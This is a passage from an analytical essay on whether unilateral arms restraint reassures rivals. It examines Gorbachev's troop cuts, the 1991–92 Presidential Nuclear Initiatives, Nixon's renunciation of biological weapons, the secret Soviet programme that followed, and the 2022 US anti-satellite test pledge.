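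The National Security Archive harshly criticizes this delay, arguing that Soviet records show Gorbachev was ready for deep nuclear cuts at the start of 1989 and that Bush lost at least a year. Those records support the analysts who believed that Gorbachev had truly changed course. But Bush could not read them at the time, and the 1991 coup showed that his fear of a reversal had some basis. His caution is easier to defend as doubt that Gorbachev would stay in power than as doubt about Gorbachev's aims.

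A state can succeed in reassuring its rival and still get a disappointing response. Americans came to view the Soviet Union more favourably, but Gorbachev did not get everything he wanted. Walsh points out that the United States cooperated readily on political questions, such as changing NATO to reassure Moscow, but gave little economic aid. He attributes the limited aid to American domestic politics, since Congress favoured more generous aid but Bush preferred to give less and could block it.

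### Why did beliefs change?

Kydd argues that Americans revised their beliefs because the Soviet Union did things that a hostile state would have avoided. Other scholars give more weight to the meetings between leaders or to Gorbachev's reforms at home. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, whom Bowen places among scholars who stress material pressures, attribute the Soviet retreat mainly to economic decline. Their argument is about why Moscow acted, but it also affects what Americans should have learned from those actions.

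| Explanation | When American beliefs should have changed |
|---|---|
| Costly signals | After acts that a hostile state would have avoided, and among hawks as well as doves |
| Economic decline | As evidence of Soviet weakness grew, with little added by the gestures themselves |
| Personal contact | After summits, and mostly among the people who attended them |
| Domestic reform | From about 1986, before the main military concessions |

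The contrast between the testing pause and the later steps supports Kydd's model. He found that American opinion shifted in response to the INF Treaty, the withdrawal from Afghanistan, the troop cuts and the acceptance of the revolutions in Eastern Europe. Bush also used much the same reasoning as Kydd in his directive, which he wrote to ask for steps that would be hard to undo.

The troop cuts alone fit Kydd's account less well, because they did not change the minds of Bush and Scowcroft for most of a year. Kydd and Bowen may disagree partly because Kydd looked at a wide range of politicians, commentators and newspaper editorials, while Bowen concentrated on a few senior officials. Opinion in the country could have shifted while the White House remained cautious.

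The timing of Reagan's change favours domestic reform as the explanation. Gorbachev released the physicist Andrei Sakharov, the best-known Soviet dissident, from internal exile in December 1986, a year before the INF Treaty. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, later wrote that the release impressed some of Gorbachev's severest critics. Jack Matlock, who advised Reagan on Soviet affairs, thought the new Soviet attitude to human rights probably did most to convince Shultz that the two governments had compatible goals.

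Reform at home is also a safer signal than disarmament, because freeing a dissident leaves a government about equally safe whatever its rival does, while scrapping tanks puts it in danger if the rival keeps its own. A benign government can therefore take such a step even when it deeply distrusts the other side. In Kydd's game, the loss from being cheated falls almost to zero, so the step does not have to be small. A hostile government that depends on repression may be much less willing to copy it.

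Domestic reform is weak evidence because a government can treat its own citizens better and still threaten its neighbours. Bush and Scowcroft knew about all these reforms but still wanted to see changes in the Soviet armed forces. The reforms may have made Reagan's advisers willing to believe in military concessions, but they could not replace those concessions for Bush's advisers.

Supporters of the personal explanation can point to Reagan's friendship with Gorbachev. According to the National Security Archive's (2017) summary of their book on the summits, Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton see the meetings as a learning process that greatly reduced each side's sense of threat. But the meetings often coincided with substantial concessions. The leaders signed the INF Treaty at the Washington summit, and Bush met Gorbachev at Malta soon after the Berlin Wall opened, so it is hard to separate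 the effect of the conversations from that of the events. The Governors Island meeting is a more useful test, because Bush met Gorbachev there on the day of the speech and remained sceptical. Bowen finds little support for the idea that face-to-face contact explains how Americans assessed the troop cuts.

There is good evidence that Gorbachev was under economic pressure to make the cuts. His remarks to the Politburo show how heavy the military burden was, and the Heritage Foundation noted that a shrinking pool of recruits made a force of five million hard to maintain. Bertram (1988), in *Gorbachev demonstrated weakness strength*, wrote that Gorbachev had made a diplomatic virtue out of economic necessity.

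But economic pressure doesn't explain why Gorbachev gave up forces without getting anything in return. He could have offered the same tanks in negotiations, as American intelligence expected him to, and his generals objected to unilateral cuts. He also didn't need to remove river-crossing units from Eastern Europe to save money. Economic decline probably explains why he wanted to spend less on the army, while his wish to reassure the West helps to explain which forces he cut and why he didn't wait for a treaty.

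These explanations seem to apply to different Americans at different times. Reform and personal contact help explain why Reagan and Shultz changed their minds by 1988. The troop withdrawals and the peaceful loss of Eastern Europe probably mattered more to Bush's more suspicious advisers, because the Soviet Union was actually giving up the power that worried them.

### A cut by a declining power

Economic need makes a cut less informative because a hostile state may need the money too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer sees a 30% chance that the Soviet Union is benign and thinks a benign Soviet Union would make the cut 90% of the time. If a hostile one would make it only 10% of the time, seeing the cut raises the observer's estimate that the Soviet Union is benign to about 79%. If poverty would force a hostile one to make it 60% of the time, the estimate rises only to about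 39%. Two analysts could therefore see the same tanks leave and reach different conclusions. Those who suspected a search for "breathing space" thought, as in the second case, that a hostile Soviet Union might well make the cut too.

If a rich leading power gave up something valuable that it could easily afford to keep, its rival could not attribute the sacrifice to poverty. In that respect, its cut could be more convincing than Gorbachev's.

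In other respects, reassurance would be harder for a leading power than it was for Gorbachev. The Soviet Union led in conventional forces in Europe, so he gave up part of an advantage, but his country was falling behind overall. Even if he had been deceiving the West, a weaker Soviet Union would have had fewer chances to exploit Western trust. A state that is pulling ahead will have more such chances each year.

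## What did the 1991 Presidential Nuclear Initiatives achieve?

By September 1991 the United States was pulling far ahead of the Soviet Union. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, and hardliners in Moscow had just failed to overthrow Gorbachev. On 27 September President Bush announced that, whatever Moscow did, the United States would destroy or withdraw thousands of its tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range weapons meant for use on or near a battlefield. Gorbachev replied eight days later with cuts of his own. These announcements were the first two of the four Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

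The initiatives are the main case in which the stronger side went first, and they removed more nuclear weapons than any treaty had. But they are weak evidence that restraint can reassure a suspicious rival, because the United States no longer needed most of what Bush gave up and Moscow already wanted similar cuts.

### Who gave up what

Gorbachev answered on Soviet television on 5 October. He resigned on 25 December as the Soviet Union broke up, and Russia took over its commitments. On 28 January 1992 Bush announced further cuts, this time only to strategic weapons, long-range weapons that could strike the other country's homeland. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, replied the next day, confirming Gorbachev's main promises and giving exact fractions for some that Gorbachev had left vague.

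The table draws mainly on *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch 2018), by a former American arms control official. The Russian column shows what Moscow promised, which may differ from what it did.

| | United States | Soviet Union, then Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy | All ground-launched tactical warheads (about 2,100) and about half of the navy's tactical weapons | All nuclear artillery shells, land mines and short-range missile warheads; half of air-defence warheads; a third of naval and half of air-launched tactical weapons |
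| Withdraw and store | The navy's other tactical weapons, including all nuclear Tomahawk cruise missiles | The remaining naval and air-defence warheads |
| Take off alert | All strategic bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles | All strategic bombers and 503 long-range missiles |
| Stop building | Mobile long-range missiles and a new short-range missile for bombers; later, B-2 bombers beyond the twentieth and new Trident warheads | A small mobile missile and a short-range missile for bombers; later, two types of bomber and long-range cruise missiles |

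Some of the Soviet entries were smaller concessions than they appear. Soviet bombers were not routinely on alert. The 503 missiles included some that the Soviet Union had already deactivated, according to an American analysis of October 1991 in The Black Vault's *Gorbachev’s Response to the US Nuclear Initiative*. Gorbachev also offered to retire three missile submarines, but he had to scrap them anyway under START, the strategic weapons treaty the two countries had signed in July.

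Nearly all the American steps were unconditional. Koch identifies only two that needed a Soviet response: talks on subjects such as the safe storage of warheads, and a formal agreement to eliminate land-based missiles with multiple warheads. In January Bush proposed that if Russia gave up all such missiles, the United States would scrap its Peacekeeper missiles, leave a single warhead on each Minuteman, remove about a third of the warheads on its submarines and convert many bombers to conventional use. This offer led to the START II treaty, which never entered into force.

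Bush followed Osgood's advice by announcing his steps publicly and without waiting for a bargain. But he also listed exactly what he wanted from Moscow and opened with a large, sudden step, both of which Osgood had warned against.

### A plan made in three weeks

Bush was on holiday in Maine when he ordered his aides to start drafting a disarmament proposal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* (2011). They could put it together in about three weeks because most of the ideas already existed. Brent Scowcroft had wanted nuclear cruise missiles off American ships since the mid-1980s. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had asked for a study of tactical weapons, and it recommended scrapping nuclear artillery as expensive, unreliable and largely obsolete. Corin reports in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that the Pentagon's civilian policy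 staff strongly opposed the recommendation.

Only a few people worked on the plan. Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* notes that they left out the State Department until the last moment. Allied leaders and Gorbachev learned of the plan hours before the speech. Bush telephoned Gorbachev that morning for 28 minutes, according to the times in the White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1991).

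Bush ruled out a treaty mainly because of the coup attempt. For part of August, American officials did not know who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. By September they expected Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to become independent with nuclear warheads on their territory. Tactical warheads worried them most, because these were small, widely scattered and easy to move. START had taken nearly a decade to negotiate, and the Soviet Union would dissolve within three months.

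These fears were partly exaggerated. Corin points out that the Soviet army, which had the same worry, had moved its tactical weapons out of most of the republics by early 1991. But many remained in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, the three republics that also had strategic weapons.

### How many warheads the initiatives removed

The American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads in December 1990 to 10,979 in December 1994. Koch writes that no other period in American nuclear history saw so large a cut in so short a time, and she considers the initiatives largely responsible for the most sweeping nuclear reductions in history. However, the initiatives account for only part of the American cut.

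Corin cites an estimate by the nuclear researcher Joshua Handler that the United States had 7,165 tactical weapons in 1991 and 1,670 in 2001, a fall of 5,495. Even if the initiatives had removed all 5,495 by the end of 1994, those weapons would make up only 53% of the 10,413 warheads that left the stockpile in those four years. Counting only the about 2,100 ground-launched warheads that Bush ordered destroyed gives 20%. The initiatives therefore directly covered between a fifth and a little over half of the reduction. The rest came from strategic weapons, many of which had to be cut under START, and from tactical weapons that the United States was already retiring.

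Even that range covers everything Bush ordered cut, including any weapons that would have left service anyway. Corin describes sceptics who think both countries would have cut just as deeply without the initiatives. That is plausible for nuclear artillery, since NATO had called in July 1990 for eliminating these weapons from Europe. But NATO wanted to do this through an agreement with Moscow, which could have taken years.

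Stockpile totals also understate the effect, because a cruise missile moved from a ship to a bunker remains in the total. The United States removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea by the end of 1991 and from its surface ships and attack submarines by the middle of 1992. The number of navy units certified to use nuclear weapons fell from 200 to 38. These changes made a local clash less likely to turn nuclear, even where the warheads were not destroyed.

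Nobody outside the Soviet government knew how many tactical weapons it had in 1991. Handler put the number between 15,000 and 21,700, and the Russian number in 2001 at 3,590. Adding the American cuts gives a joint reduction of about 17,000 weapons if the low starting figure is right, and nearly 24,000 if the high one is. This probably explains why Corin credits the initiatives with cutting perhaps 17,000 weapons, while Sokov and Potter, who start from almost 22,000 Soviet weapons, credit them with cutting at least 25,000.

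### Was it a costly signal?

The United States had acquired its tactical nuclear weapons to make up for the Warsaw Pact's larger conventional forces. By 1991 the Pact was gone, and Soviet troops had pulled back beyond the range of American ground-launched weapons. The war against Iraq earlier that year had shown how much the United States could achieve with conventional weapons alone. In effect, the United States, now the stronger power, gave up weapons it had needed when its conventional forces in Europe were weaker.

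Many of the weapons had also become a political burden. Anti-nuclear feeling was growing in Germany and South Korea, and NATO allies were increasingly unwilling to accept new ground-launched models. Earlier in September the Senate had voted against funding three of the missile programmes that Bush then cancelled.

Bush also risked much less at home than Gorbachev had in 1988, when his troop cuts angered his generals. According to Sokov and Potter, the Joint Chiefs' first package was bolder than the one Bush announced, because it would have eliminated all the navy's tactical weapons. Civilians in the Pentagon insisted on keeping many of the cruise missile warheads in storage. A Soviet analyst who knew this would have had little reason to think Bush had overruled his armed forces for the sake of peace.

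Gorbachev had proposed several of the steps years before, as the National Security Archive points out, so Washington did not have to guess what Moscow would welcome. But the United States had rejected those proposals while it still valued the weapons, and adopted them once it didn't. The reversal is therefore better evidence of the weapons' reduced value to the United States than of American intentions.

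American fear that the Soviet Union would lose control of its warheads weakens the signal further. A hostile American government would have feared stolen warheads as much as a benign one, and either would have given up some unwanted artillery shells if that could get thousands of Soviet warheads under guard.

Ending the bomber alert after 35 years carried more military risk, because bombers that are not ready to take off are easier to destroy in a surprise attack. The decision showed that Bush did not expect a Soviet attack and was not about to launch one. But he could have restored the alert quickly, so ending it revealed little about what the United States might do five years later.

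Bush acted unilaterally on weapons he could spare but bargained over those he still valued. He refused to stop nuclear testing, remove American bombs from Europe, destroy all naval tactical weapons or promise never to use nuclear weapons first. When a Soviet negotiator at talks that autumn asked for a comment on Moscow's new one-year halt to testing, the American official Stephen Hadley replied that he had "little to say", according to a record published by the National Security Archive. Bush also asked Moscow to give up its land-based missiles with several warheads. These were the core of the Soviet arsenal, while the best American missiles of that kind were on submarines. He did not offer to cut the submarine force until January, and then only in return for Russian cuts.

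In *Following START*, Fuhrmann and Early test several theories against the record and conclude that Bush's personal willingness to take risks best explains the initiatives. That may explain why the plan was so large and went ahead so fast, since a more cautious president might have spent months consulting allies and Congress. But a president can take risks with his allies and his own bureaucracy without giving a rival much chance to exploit him, and Moscow would have learned much about American aims only if Bush had given it that chance.

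### Reassurance or coordination?

Another possibility is that the two governments already trusted each other enough, and the announcements let them do together what both wanted to do. In that case, many of the Soviet steps should have been under way before Bush's speech, and the two sides should have turned to practical details almost at once. If the speech instead reassured a suspicious rival, Soviet leaders should have changed their plans because of something they learned about the United States.

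The record mostly fits coordination between the two governments. The Soviet army had begun bringing tactical weapons home before Bush's speech, partly because an armed nationalist movement in Azerbaijan had tried to seize some. On 30 September, three days after the speech, Moscow announced that it had reduced its bomber alert, according to an American assessment published by the National Security Archive. An American team flew to Moscow on 5 October to argue for a positive reply, and Soviet officials handed its leader the text of one soon after he arrived. The National Security Archive's *Record of the Main Content of Consultations* (1991) shows that the two delegations spent up to nine hours the next day on what the Soviet side called the "practical aspects" of the initiatives. By the end of the month Gorbachev had given Bush a paper, preserved in Chernyaev's *Excerpt from the Anatoly S.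 Chernyaev Diary* (1991), that set deadlines for destroying each type of weapon, the last of them in 2000.

None of the motives that analysts have found for Gorbachev's reply depends on a new belief about American intentions. In November 1991 the CIA attributed the reply's speed and content to Soviet worries about the security of the warheads, and to Gorbachev's wish to show that he was still a credible negotiating partner (an extract appears in the Center for History and New Media's *CIA briefing on Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces*). Sokov and Potter add that he wanted to save money.

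Bush had stopped suspecting Gorbachev of trickery. The National Security Archive (2021) concludes that throughout 1991 the United States tried to support Gorbachev personally and keep the Soviet Union together, because officials feared a violent break-up like Yugoslavia's, but with nuclear weapons.

Some mistrust remained. Gorbachev first said publicly that the proposal was serious but "raises many questions in my mind", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Vows Response to Arms Cuts*. He had asked Bush about aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines, and British and French weapons. His reply was also faster and broader than the most optimistic American official would have predicted, so Washington had not been sure of him. But these look like the doubts of governments working out a deal, and neither seems to have feared that the other was about to attack.

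The initiatives resemble cooperative pooling in Kydd's model, in which neither side learns much about the other. They are therefore a poor test of whether a leading power's restraint can reassure a rival that fears it. They are better evidence that when trust already exists, one side can start a large mutual reduction within weeks by going first.

Bush's cuts may also have reassured Ukraine and the other republics. Koch suggests that they would have been reluctant to hand over warheads that would only enlarge the Russian arsenal. They could agree more easily if Moscow was going to destroy the warheads and the United States was destroying its own. By the spring of 1992, all the tactical weapons outside Russia had been sent there. It is hard to say how much the American example contributed, but the transfer may be the initiatives' most useful result, because it kept several new states from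 starting out with thousands of portable nuclear weapons.

### Promises without inspectors

In his reply, Gorbachev offered to negotiate a binding treaty on tactical weapons, with verification. The United States was not ready to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union collapsed soon afterwards. The initiatives therefore remained pledges made in speeches, with no inspections, agreed starting figures or shared definitions.

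Bush had asked Moscow to put its remaining naval warheads in "central storage", and Gorbachev had agreed, but the two governments soon found that they disagreed about what the term meant. A treaty would probably have defined it. The Americans thought it meant depots far from the ships and aircraft that could use the weapons. The Russians meant any depot run by the 12th Main Directorate, the branch of the defence ministry that guards nuclear warheads, and some of those depots were on naval bases. In 2007 the head of the directorate said that Russia no longer kept tactical weapons on its ships and submarines but could put them back if necessary. Russia may have kept its promise as it understood it while leaving the weapons close to the ships, which the Americans had wanted to prevent.

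At first the two sides sent each other detailed reports on their progress. The Russian reports grew less informative, and eventually the exchange stopped. From 1997 Russia and NATO also shared the percentages of weapons they had cut, but they stopped after the 1999 war in Kosovo.

Both countries took longer than planned. The United States had planned to finish by 1998 but took until 2003, mainly because it had limited capacity to dismantle warheads. Russia missed its 2000 deadline. In the spring of 2004 it said it had cut its tactical weapons by 75% and was almost done. Six months later its foreign ministry described the initiatives as a goodwill gesture and said Russia was not bound by them. No treaty required Russia to comply, and it faced no penalty for withdrawing.

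Even so, Russia probably went on destroying the weapons. Sokov and Potter think it finished two or three years after that announcement. But how many weapons remained after a 75% cut depends on the starting number. Russia would have been left with 3,750 tactical weapons if the Soviet Union had 15,000 in 1991, and 5,500 if it had 22,000. American officials could therefore have accepted the Russian percentage whether or not they suspected cheating.

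Cuts to bombers are easier to check than cuts to nuclear artillery shells. The United States left several hundred chopped-up B-52s in the open at an air base in Arizona for months so that Russian satellites could photograph them. Satellites cannot count shells in a bunker, which is one reason this kind of restraint is hard to prove, even for a government that practises it honestly.

The American officials whom Koch interviewed for an earlier study all considered the initiatives a success. They had been willing to make the American cuts alone, so even an incomplete Russian response was a gain. That is a fair defence of the policy, though it comes from people who helped to make it. Their willingness to cut alone again suggests that the United States gave up little.

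Others drew a more cautious lesson from the 1991 initiatives. When President George W. Bush offered in 2001 to cut strategic weapons informally, as his father had done with the initiatives, President Putin agreed to match him but wanted a treaty, and the two signed a very short one. When the Senate approved the New START treaty in 2010, it required the president to seek negotiations on verifiable cuts to tactical weapons.

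Sokov and Potter cite an estimate that Russia had about 1,000 active tactical weapons in 2012, a small fraction of the Soviet total. In 2010 the United States decided to retire the naval cruise missile warheads it had kept in storage, but some of its nuclear bombs remain in Europe. In 2018 Russia's foreign ministry unexpectedly declared that the initiatives were still fully relevant. Both countries have since moved away from them. The last Soviet tactical warheads left Belarus in 1992, but in 2023 Putin said that Russia had sent tactical warheads there. That same year, Congress ordered the development of a new nuclear cruise missile for American submarines.

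## Why has restraint sometimes gone unanswered or been exploited?

The best-known cases of unilateral restraint are ones that a rival answered, as Khrushchev did in 1963 and Gorbachev did in 1991, so studying only those would make restraint seem more effective than it is. Bowen examined nine Soviet attempts at reassurance and judges that American policymakers assessed five correctly and four incorrectly. The four included a Soviet troop cut in 1956 and the 1955 treaty under which Soviet troops left Austria.

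American restraint has failed too. In 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly enlarged its own programme. In 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in missile tests, but neither Russia nor China made the same promise.

### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme and limit itself to defensive research. In the same statement, Nixon (1969) backed the aims of a British draft treaty banning biological warfare. In February 1970 he extended the policy to toxins, poisons made by living things. The stocks to be destroyed included over 200 pounds of anthrax and 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin.

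*The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, ed., 2001), a collection of declassified records, shows that Washington did not think it was giving up much by renouncing these weapons. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for a policy review in April 1969 because he expected growing public criticism. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had given Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, studies showing that the weapons were risky and of limited use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought only one toxin was worth developing further, and it was meant to incapacitate people rather than kill them.

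A hostile American government could also have given up weapons it found nearly useless, so by Kydd's standard the renunciation was weak evidence of peaceful intent. Nixon's directive weakened that evidence further by allowing whatever offensive work was needed to develop defences. A laboratory that tests a vaccine against weaponised anthrax needs some weaponised anthrax, and an outsider would struggle to tell what the anthrax was for.

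### A treaty and a secret programme

For years, the Soviet response made unilateral restraint look successful. Before Nixon's announcement, Moscow had proposed a single ban on chemical and biological weapons, and the two foreign ministers had discussed it, according to the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Moscow opposed Britain's plan to ban biological weapons separately, then accepted it in 1971. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

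American and Soviet negotiators had weakened the Biological Weapons Convention from the start by dropping two parts of the British draft, a ban on research and a provision for on-site inspection (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*).

At the end of 1971, according to Leitenberg, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet offensive biological weapons programme. The programme was illegal from 1975, when the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. It grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production facilities, many of them under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. At least seven or eight plants were ready to produce thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them.

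### What Moscow could see

The United States carried out Nixon's order between 1970 and 1972, and American and foreign journalists watched it dispose of the agents and munitions. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team of four officials through former weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that the conversion had hardly begun and that Petrovsky complained his visit was superficial.

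In any case, the visit came too late. By the end of 1971, while the Americans were still destroying their stocks, Moscow had decided to expand its programme. When it made that decision, it had only an announcement and some incomplete disposal work to judge by.

The Soviet Union was also receiving false reports that the American programme continued. Since 1965 the FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence misleading information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that the United States was still running a covert offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the operation, which Leitenberg calls "incomprehensibly foolish", only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

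Historians disagree about how much damage the deception did, and Leitenberg has taken two positions. In a 2012 book, he and Zilinskas wrote that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later he told Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the convention. He had interviewed former officials and senior weapons scientists, and the false reports do not appear in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992.

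That evidence is thin. The papers date from at least 15 years after the decision, and Zilinskas warns that even managers in Biopreparat lacked the clearance to know how the leadership reached it. The Soviet documents from the time remain classified, so nobody can yet show how Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, interpreted Nixon's step. But the false reports reached Moscow while officials there were arguing over a new programme, and they would have helped anyone who wanted one.

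Wampler suggests another reason for Soviet suspicion. The CIA had kept a small stock of biological agents in violation of Nixon's order, including 100 grams of anthrax and some smallpox. A Senate investigation revealed the stock only in 1975, so unless Soviet spies knew about it earlier, it could have helped keep the Soviet programme going but could not have helped start its expansion.

The Soviet weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had all attended briefings where the KGB told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so their country had to do the same. Some thought this a crude appeal to patriotism. Zilinskas believes that the heads of Soviet intelligence knew the American programme had closed but did not necessarily tell officials lower down. This is an inference, but he cites other cases in which military intelligence greatly exaggerated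 American strength, which helped the generals get money.

### Reasons that had little to do with Nixon

The expansion had powerful supporters who wanted it for their own purposes. Soviet genetics was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected the modern science of heredity. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist with access to Brezhnev, wanted money to catch up in genetic engineering. Former colleagues credit him with saying that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas admits the quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the former weapons scientists interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov did more than anyone to win over the leadership.

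His main ally in the armed forces was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme. Smirnov had to overcome colleagues who thought biological weapons were ineffective and unnecessary for a country with so many nuclear ones. Zilinskas thinks Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case, because the United States had publicly said the weapons had little military use. If so, American restraint had some effect in Moscow, although the sceptics it helped still lost the argument.

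Fear of China was another reason, and US restraint could not have eased it. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and many of the interviewed scientists thought the weapons were meant for use against China's much larger population.

The new programme also made military sense to its supporters whether or not they believed Nixon. If he was lying, the Soviet Union needed to keep up, and if he was telling the truth, it could become the only country with advanced biological weapons, which its enemies would not know about and could not defend against. Similarly, in a single round of Kydd's game, a hostile state does better by defecting whatever the other side does, so reassurance can change only a benign state's behaviour.

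However, the Soviet state may not have been uniformly hostile. In the same years it was negotiating limits on nuclear missiles, and Brezhnev left most military decisions to the armed forces. In a remark quoted by Zilinskas, Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that the communists would have to "string along with the capitalists for a while" but would continue massive military programmes. If the remark is genuine, he saw no conflict between the two policies.

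The Soviet biological weapons programme threatened the United States less than its size suggests. Leitenberg found no evidence of a long-range missile carrying a biological warhead, and Soviet bombers fitted with the weapons could not have reached the continental United States outside Alaska. American nuclear forces would still have deterred an attack. The programme mainly endangered Europe, NATO forces there and China, whose people had no say in Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons.

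### The promise not to destroy satellites

A direct-ascent anti-satellite missile flies straight at a satellite from the ground or from an aircraft. Testing one on a real satellite leaves fragments that can wreck other spacecraft. In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites this way, and the seven people on the International Space Station had to take shelter. On 18 April 2022, the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of such missiles.

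Other countries could easily check that the United States was keeping its promise not to conduct destructive anti-satellite tests. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) quotes the State Department as calling it "verifiable and attributable by many parties". The 16 destructive tests since 1968 had left more than 6,300 pieces of debris, which many governments and companies track. A Chinese test in 2007 produced over 3,500 of those pieces.

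But the United States gave up very little by making the promise. SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022) describes it as formalizing a policy that had been implicit since 2008, when the United States last shot down a satellite. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) notes that Washington had not said since the Cold War that it intended to field a dedicated weapon of this type, and that the wording still allowed some development and testing. The country also depends heavily on satellites, so it gains more than most from having less debris in orbit. Some analysts doubt that destructive tests have much strategic or military value for anyone (Federation of American Scientists, *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*).

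The United States could therefore have made the same promise even if it planned to attack Chinese satellites in a war. It already knew it could destroy satellites, because it had done so in 1985 and 2008.

In December 2022 the United Nations General Assembly called on all states to make the commitment, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, objecting that the resolution left states free to develop, keep and use the missiles. They wanted a binding treaty on weapons in space. The dispute was partly an old one, since the two countries had long promoted their own draft treaty, which the United States had opposed without offering an alternative, according to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*. The pledge helped put Washington in a less defensive position in these votes, so Moscow and Beijing had grounds for seeing it as a diplomatic manoeuvre. Their objection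 to its narrowness was fair, but it also spared them from giving up anything themselves.

By 2025, 37 other countries had joined the United States in pledging not to hold destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. But none of them had ever held such a test, and Russia, China and India, the only other countries to have destroyed satellites with these missiles, had not joined. The pledge was voluntary, and it is unclear whether the American government still considers itself bound by it in 2026.

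The pledge seems to have achieved almost nothing as reassurance. It did better at its stated purpose of establishing a norm of responsible behaviour, since Russia or China would now have to defy a large majority of governments to test again. Neither country could exploit the American restraint, because the United States had not made itself any weaker.

### Why sceptics stay sceptical

Existing beliefs can keep even a costly signal from reassuring its receiver. Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun examined this in *The Price of Peace* (2020), using two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals were most likely to change the minds of people who had needed reassurance least, so opinions moved further apart. Kertzer and his co-authors attribute this to motivated scepticism, the habit of accepting evidence that fits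 one's outlook and finding fault with evidence that doesn't.

Some of that divergence would occur even among people with no such habit. Suppose two observers agree that a benign state is three times as likely as a hostile one to make a certain cut. One starts 50% confident that the state is benign, and the cut raises that to 75%. The other starts at 10% and rises to 25%. The gap between them grows from 40 points to 50, although both reasoned correctly. To show bias, an experimenter has to find that the sceptic judged the evidence itself differently.

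The Soviet view was that the American government had closed its own biological weapons laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies. This had become almost impossible to disprove. Visiting the closed laboratories would provide no evidence against it, because a lying government would have closed them too. Between 1971 and 1992, Soviet intelligence never found a site where such work was going on, but the belief survived. It also suited the people who held it, since their budgets depended on it.

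American audiences in Kim's survey were similarly resistant, as were students with little trust in each other in the Yoder and Haynes experiment. If Quek's finding about threats also holds for reassurance, a small cost persuades only when the state can recover it. The satellite pledge would then have had little chance of persuading anyone, because the United States could not recover anything by keeping it.

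Public promises can still help, as Takei's experiment on reputation suggests, but they help most where other governments can observe a breach, because a state's reputation suffers only if it is caught breaking its word. A destructive satellite test would expose the culprit within hours. Biological weapons are among the easiest to hide, and the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention for years without losing much of its reputation.

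### Leaders who cannot answer in kind

A government may believe a rival's restraint is sincere and still be unable to match it, for example because its own public might object. Beijing has presented its trade war with the United States as a national struggle like the Opium War. This helped build support for enduring the costs, but it also made concessions harder to defend at home.

Ordinary Chinese people may be more flexible than this suggests. Researchers ran matching survey experiments in the United States and China, randomly varying which country cut its tariffs first and how the other responded. When the United States went first, Chinese respondents preferred that their government cut tariffs in return rather than do nothing. Between 77% and 84% approved of a return cut, whether it was smaller than the American one, equal to it or larger. The corresponding American figures were 67% to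 72%.

In both countries, approval dropped sharply when their own side made the first concession and the other side gave back less. A leader who starts a series of concessions may therefore lose support at home over a reply that the rival's public considers generous enough.

These results concern tariffs, and cutting a tariff also makes goods cheaper for the respondents. They might be less willing to match a cut in weapons, which brings them no such benefit. They were also judging a hypothetical policy that no politician or newspaper had yet attacked. The findings make it harder to assume that Chinese public opinion rules out a friendly reply, but they don't measure what the army or the party would accept.

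The Soviet biological programme shows how much those institutions can matter. In November 1986 the Politburo began discussing whether to destroy the stocks while keeping the rest of the programme, but destruction apparently did not start until late 1989. In October 1989 the director of a major weapons laboratory defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats raised the matter with Gorbachev or his foreign minister as many as fifteen times.

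Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents prove that he knew about it. Soviet records published by the National Security Archive show that senior officials chose to keep concealing it after the defection. According to Leitenberg, military officials also habitually lied to Gorbachev, who was at his weakest and relying on hardliners for support. It is unclear whether he was unable to close the programme or unwilling to take the risk. Either way, he was hiding an illegal arsenal while withdrawing tanks from Eastern Europe, so his honesty about tanks was poor evidence of his honesty about other weapons.

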